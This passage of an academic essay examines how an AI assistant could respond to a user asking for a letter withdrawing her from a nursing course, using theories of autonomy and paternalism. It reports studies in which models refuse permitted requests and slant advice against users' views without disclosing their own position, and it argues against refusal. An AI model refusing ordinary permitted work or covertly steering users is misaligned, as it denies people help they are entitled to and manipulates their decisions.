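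The researchers also asked 468 people to grade 900 of the replies. Individual graders' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model's agreement with the average human score was higher, at 0.58. Its grades may therefore be a fair summary of people's opinions, but people disagree about what supports a person's agency, especially about how to encourage learning.

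### Intrusion, duty and authority

In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 people responded to assistants that took varying degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. She seems to use "soft" to describe how far a system intrudes, which is closer to Khader's usage than to Christman's, so the result does not show that people accept interference only when their judgement is impaired.

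The participants did not always think that the actions they resisted reduced their autonomy. A man may dislike an assistant rebooking his train even if he agrees that the new train suits him better and that he could change it back. His annoyance shows that he wants a say, which is a reason to ask him first. But it does not measure whether he governs himself, and neither does acceptance, since people can get used to an assistant that takes over more and more.

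Unlike these studies, *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) specifically addresses users whose wishes conflict with their duties to others or with someone's authority over them. This doctoral project, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, outlines a benchmark covering three kinds of dilemma: a person's own judgement against an authority's, her own interests against her obligations, and choices that depend on her values. Each scenario specifies the user's role, such as student, patient or employee, and a constraint, such as a workplace hierarchy.

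The benchmark classifies the advice as conformity, assertion or compromise. It also scores whether an assistant leaves the decision to the user, offers her alternatives and treats her as competent. The competence criterion draws on relational theories of autonomy, including Mackenzie's. In Ghanbari Haez's experiments, the models strongly favoured compromise. They pushed users in less powerful roles towards negotiated deference and gave users in more powerful roles more support for asserting themselves.

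The short paper does not report how large this difference was. If it is substantial, it should worry anyone who shares Benson's concerns, because people already used to deferring would hear from an assistant that they should. But cautious advice to a junior employee is sometimes reasonable, because she may lose her job by defying her manager, while the manager risks little by being blunt with her. An assistant can also help her give way tactically, in what Sperry calls external bargaining, without suggesting that she ought to. To test whether the difference reflects prudence or prejudice, researchers could keep the penalty for defiance the same and change only the user's role.

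### Preferences formed under oppression

No study or benchmark described here measures whether a user formed her preference under oppression. Sharma and colleagues compare people's judgements with their deeper values but do not examine where those values came from. If a woman's deepest principle is that a wife must obey, an assistant that helps her obey does not disempower her by their definition, as long as she has her facts right. The invented users in HumanAgencyBench have no upbringing. Mihale-Wilson studied people's reactions to assistants, and Ghanbari Haez's roles describe how much power a user has now but not how she formed her preferences.

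This would be very hard to measure. Herdağdelen and colleagues could trace the agent's influence only because they had assigned its opinions randomly, and researchers cannot randomly assign girls to an oppressive childhood. An assistant could ask about a user's past, but her answers might not reveal a norm she has fully absorbed, and many users would resent the questions. It is more likely to notice present circumstances, because people often mention them. A user who writes that her husband keeps her wages and rings her at work has described the kind of control that concerns Oshana, whatever she believes about marriage.

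## An assistant's reply to one request under each account

A user called Ruth asks an AI assistant to write a letter withdrawing her from her nursing course. She explains that her husband thinks a mother belongs at home, and that she agrees. The letter would take seconds to write, and nobody has hit her. In Helen's case, the danger she faced helped determine the response, but here the assistant has to rely on the theories of autonomy.

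### What the message reveals

The assistant can tell from the message that Ruth is enrolled on a course, what her husband thinks, and that she says she agrees with him, but not why she says so. She may have believed since childhood that mothers belong at home, or she may have given in after a month of quarrels. She may be failing anatomy and be glad of a respectable reason to leave. Her husband may be reading over her shoulder, or may have typed the message himself. The assistant probably also doesn't know whether her college would let her defer.

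The assistant could fill some of these gaps by asking Ruth. But if she has fully absorbed the norm, her answers will reflect it, and if her husband is in the room, she may write what he wants to read. The assistant could also guess from her country or religion. But *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes how to generate cultural norms to guide a model's advice, warns that such guidance may present a community as uniform or treat a common practice as an obligation.

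Learning that Ruth made the decision with her husband would not help much, since couples with children usually decide such things together. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), on socially assistive technology, proposes that designers ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it alone?" Ruth could rely heavily on her husband's opinion and still have the authority to decide, but her message doesn't show whether she has it.

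### Five replies

The assistant might reply in any of five ways:

1. Write the letter.
2. Write the letter and add that her college may let her defer her place.
3. Ask one question before writing, such as whether she would like to be able to return.
4. Argue that mothers do not belong at home any more than fathers do.
5. Refuse to write the letter.

On Friedman's procedural account, Ruth has probably done enough to count as autonomous. She mentions the norm and reaffirms it, so the assistant should write the letter. Christman's test is whether she would feel alienated from her wish if she considered how she came to have it. The assistant cannot reliably answer this for her, but it can make her reflection easier by mentioning deferral. The information is useful whatever she values, since even a woman with very strict views about motherhood may want to be a nurse once her children have grown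 up.

A procedural theorist could also accept a question, as long as the assistant would ask other people the same thing. Another user might want to resign from her job and start a nursing course because her husband thinks a wife should have a profession, and she agrees. If the assistant questions Ruth and not this woman, it is testing their values. It could stay neutral by asking both of them about steps they cannot easily undo. For the same reason, a procedural account gives the assistant no grounds to argue against Ruth's norm in particular, unless she asks it to.

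On Stoljar's strong substantive account of 2000, if it is false that mothers belong at home and Ruth cannot see this, her wish to withdraw is not autonomous, however calmly she has thought about it. The assistant therefore has a reason to raise the norm, either by arguing against it or by asking why it applies to mothers and not to fathers. But as Sperry said of Luker's subjects, a woman can act on a norm without accepting it. If Ruth says she agrees only because the quarrels have worn her out, she doesn't need an argument against a norm she already thinks is nonsense. Stoljar later required that a woman be free to act against the norm, which gives the assistant another reason to mention deferral, because a place held open would let Ruth defy the norm next year.

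Even a strong substantive account supports refusal only if we add that others may override a choice that is not autonomous. Refusing would also be a poor remedy, since it would not make Ruth better able to see that the norm is false.

On Benson's weak substantive account, the assistant should consider whether Ruth regards herself as fit to answer for her decision. Her message gives little sign that she doesn't. If she added that her husband says she would have failed anyway and that he is probably right, the assistant could ask how her exams had gone, so that she could compare his opinion with her marks. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their grading instructions, where a user who keeps asking "Is this okay?" is only seeking reassurance, but one who writes "I trust your judgment over mine" is placing the AI above herself.

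The tone of the reply matters more on Benson's account than on the others. A letter that begins "I have decided to withdraw" presents the decision as Ruth's. If the assistant asks why she decided now, it treats her as someone who has reasons. An uninvited argument may suggest to a woman who doubts her judgement that the assistant doubts it too, and a refusal would suggest this more bluntly.

A letter with a line about deferral is acceptable under all three accounts and is probably the best reply to Ruth's message as it stands. It also fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules, which leave such decisions to the user. If the assistant has a question for Ruth, it can put it below the finished letter, so she gets what she asked for without having to answer.

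### Refusal and slanted framing as paternalism

If the assistant asks a question first, it briefly withholds the letter. This is not paternalistic if it needs the answer to write the letter, for instance because it is unclear whether Ruth wants to leave now or at the end of term. It becomes paternalistic if the assistant, for her own good, withholds the letter until she shows that she has thought hard enough.

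By Christman's definition, a refusal is paternalistic if its purpose is to protect Ruth from her own choice without her consent. It is doubtful whether an assistant has purposes in the relevant sense, so we should look at the developer's. The refusal is paternalistic if the company trained its assistant to refuse such letters to protect women from their upbringing, but not if it did so because it feared bad publicity. If the refusal is paternalistic, it is hard paternalism unless Ruth's knowledge or voluntariness is actually impaired.

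The company offers its assistant to the public as something that writes letters, which weakens the objection that nobody owes Ruth one. Her sister could decline as a matter of conscience because she wants no part in the decision, but the assistant's refusal is more like that of a clerk who writes letters for everyone else in the queue and turns Ruth away for her own sake. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines unjustified paternalism broadly enough to include this clerk, as offering a person only the options one regards as best for her without having met the burden of justifying it.

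Ruth can write the letter herself or try another assistant. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how models respond to vulnerable users, observes that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find a way round them, while uncritical compliance abdicates a duty of care. It adds that developers have left the replies in between largely unspecified. Refusal is a greater setback for someone who struggles to write formal letters. If Ruth's college fails students who stop attending without notice, she may lose the chance to return, the option the developer hoped to protect. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different kind of case. Models declined to help users get round unjust rules 75 per cent of the time, and the burden fell on the people who had to live under those rules.

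Arguing openly with Ruth does not undermine her autonomy. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us*, distinguish rational persuasion, which uses truthful and fair arguments, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, often covertly. An assistant that tells Ruth the norm is false and explains why is trying to persuade her. If it instead described deferral warmly and withdrawal gloomily, and left out the refund she would get for withdrawing by Friday, it would be withholding information. If the developer intended this for her good, it would also be paternalistic, even though she got her letter.

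Slanted advice seems to be common. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and first made each model choose a side. When asked to argue for a particular side, every model did so strongly, with almost no trace of its own choice. But when a user leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through, the replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46 per cent of the time if the model had chosen the other side, and only 16 per cent if it had chosen the same one. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose a view of its own. The pull towards the model's side was more than four times as strong on moral questions as on public policy.

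Ruth's request for a letter resembles the request for an argument, so an assistant that only writes the letter will probably not slant it. The risk arises when the assistant also advises her. Pradhan and colleagues used language models to score the replies, and their results do not show that anyone intended the slant for users' benefit. The results are still a good reason to keep the line about deferral short, and to have the assistant say so if it disagrees with her. Some people would dislike even that. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

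### Errors in detecting oppression

A developer might want its assistant to treat Ruth differently only if her request rests on internalised oppression, and might build a detector for this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 requests like Ruth's rest on internalised oppression. The detector catches 80 per cent of these (40) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 950 (95). It therefore flags 135 requests, about 70 per cent of them wrongly.

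This detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 women correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because the women it should not flag far outnumber those it should. With the same error rates, about 111 of every 1,000 requests would have to rest on internalised oppression for half the flags to be correct.

If the assistant responds to a flag with a question, the 95 women lose a few seconds and some may feel slightly insulted, while the other 40 get a chance to reconsider. That may be a fair exchange. The developer could instead drop the detector and have the assistant ask everyone. This would reach the ten women the detector missed and single nobody out, though it would bother many women who didn't need the question.

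If the assistant refuses flagged requests, 95 women who have made up their own minds don't get a letter, and they may never learn why. The 40 women whom the detector flagged correctly don't get one either. Even if the detector were never wrong, that alone would not entitle the developer to refuse them.

A real detector would be harder to assess. Nobody could measure how many cases it caught without first deciding which requests rest on internalised oppression, and Friedman and Stoljar would disagree about that. Its errors might also affect some groups more than others. To continue with invented numbers, 200 of the 950 women might mention their religion, and the detector might wrongly flag 60 of them but only 35 of the other 750. It would still misjudge 95 women in total, but women who mentioned their religion would be more than six times as likely to be misjudged as the others.

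### Influence on millions of users

The strong substantive theorist's best argument is that many replies together can reinforce a norm, even if each one has little effect. If a norm has taught a million women to want to give up their training, an assistant that helps all of them do so helps to reproduce the norm. Hospitals employ fewer mothers and come to expect fewer, and Ruth's daughter grows up among women who stayed at home. This argument counts against the view that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible, which clearly implies that the assistant should write Ruth's letter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also criticises that view.

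Doing exactly what users ask is not neutral, either. If an assistant tactfully wrote in every such letter that the student was leaving "for family reasons", the college would never learn how many students leave because nobody at home will share the childcare, and would see no reason to open a nursery. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that even asking people what they want affects what they want. They cite feminist and critical race scholars who hold that unequal power shapes preferences about work, care and obedience. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) similarly argues that whether a model's advice validates people or directs them affects which courses of action become thinkable. Ruth, for example, may never consider deferral if nobody mentions it.

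The theorist is right that an assistant influences people whatever it does, but some kinds of influence are easier to justify than others. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, represent a decision as a table with a row for each available action and a column for each way things might turn out, in which the person enters how much she would value each result. They think a machine can help her build and fill in this table, as long as it does not remove actions or change the results with rewards and penalties. By this standard, the assistant can more easily justify mentioning deferral, which adds a row to Ruth's table, than refusing her request, which is an attempt to remove one.

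The main reply to the theorist also appeals to scale. A nurse who wrongly decides that a norm is false affects her own patients, and her colleagues may disagree with her. If a company trains its opinion into an assistant, every user who accepts the norm encounters the same opinion. In a million requests with the proportions above, the assistant would misjudge 95,000 women. These mistakes would most often affect people who are already disadvantaged, because looking for internalised oppression means suspecting the oppressed. Nobody would check the norms of Meyers's macho husband if he asked for a letter to his gym.

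Users may also absorb the company's norms without noticing. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, think this risk is greatest for marginalised and non-Western users, because leading models tend to reflect Western values. They describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a biased writing assistant. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the bias noticed it, and only 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Ruth might therefore exchange one norm she has never examined for another. She would also have no chance to argue with the people who decided which norms were false, although on Stoljar's own account, respect requires decision-makers to hear people and answer them.

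The theorist can answer that a company also makes one decision for millions of people when it trains its assistant to say nothing about norms. That is true, as it is of any design. But Ruth can easily ignore a line about deferral that she doesn't need, and she may find it much harder to dismiss a judgement that her beliefs are not her own. The argument from scale is therefore a good reason to tell every user about her options, but a much weaker reason to assess her norms.

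### Reasoning with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that an AI adviser reason with each user about her own values. The adviser would build one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice meant to bring the two closer together. Ruth might have told such an adviser last year that she had wanted to be a nurse ever since one looked after her grandmother. Her new request does not fit that ambition, and Lang offers three explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her, her values may have changed, or she may still want to be a nurse but be disowning the ambition because it has become so hard.

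The adviser points out the discrepancy and asks Ruth about it. She says what has changed, and the adviser explains any doubts it has. It may ask for more explanation if the change is sudden and important, but it does not veto her decision. Lang calls this "co-reasoning" and places it between paternalism and docility. He defends it partly because the adviser depends on Ruth to learn what is happening in her life. He also thinks people sometimes have to decide what to value, and that an adviser cannot do this for them by predicting the answer.

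Co-reasoning would work well for a Ruth who has given up her ambition under pressure. The company would not need a list of false norms, and most people would rather hear their own words repeated back than be told that they are oppressed. Co-reasoning offers much less to a Ruth who has always thought that mothers belong at home, and who took up nursing only to earn some money before she had children. Her request fits her stated values, so the adviser finds no discrepancy to discuss. Benson found the same weakness in Christman's test. Lang suggests, in answer to a worry about repugnant values, that bad values may not survive much self-examination. That may be true of some people, but it is not true of the Deferential Wife.

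Asking people to justify a change of mind also favours those who argue well. Lang's adviser will not revise its picture of Ruth until she adequately supports the change, and an exhausted mother may be worse at this than a lawyer. Lang leaves the question of users with little self-insight or limited capacity for long discussions to later work. If Ruth could get her letter only by winning the argument, the adviser would in effect be refusing her, so it should write the letter even if it still has doubts. Also, if her husband uses the same account, a reminder about nursing could reveal an ambition she had kept from him.

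Buijsman and colleagues suggest a milder measure called "positive friction", in which designers deliberately interrupt a user to make her reflect. For example, the assistant might suggest that Ruth reread the letter tomorrow before sending it. They say researchers still need to find out how well such interruptions work.

### The case against automating relationships

Kempt and colleagues argue that machines can support relational autonomy but should not replace the relationships it depends on. Their example is a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion but cannot discuss it with her family or most of her friends. A chatbot gives her what they call a "reflective moment" to consider what she wants, plan her finances and find out about clinics. This may help her distinguish her own deeply held preferences from other people's expectations. Ruth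 could use a chatbot in the same way, and might find better reasons for staying at home.

They argue that a chatbot cannot do everything a friend does, because it bases its advice on its training data and on the preferences of the user and other people, not on a judgement of the user's character. It has no interests of its own, and the user cannot blame it for its mistakes. Manzini and colleagues add that an assistant can simulate care but, assuming it has no experiences, cannot care for anyone.

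The point about character may become less convincing as assistants remember more about their users, but the point about blame does not depend on how capable assistants are. If Ruth's tutor persuades her to defer and she regrets it, she can complain to the tutor, who has to answer her. How much this matters depends on the theory of autonomy. On Benson's account, if an assistant's courteous questions help Ruth trust herself to answer for her choices, it may not matter that no person is asking them. But Mackenzie makes recognition by others part of autonomy, and if this means recognition by people, no assistant could provide it.

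The advice not to automate relationships gives little help to the pregnant woman, who turns to a chatbot because she fears the people around her would reject her. It is more useful to designers, who can build assistants that put people in touch with one another. Irina needed people who would keep treating her as someone who decides for herself, and Ruth may need someone who will still be there next term. An assistant that writes Ruth's letter could add that another student with a baby might be willing to tell her how she manages.
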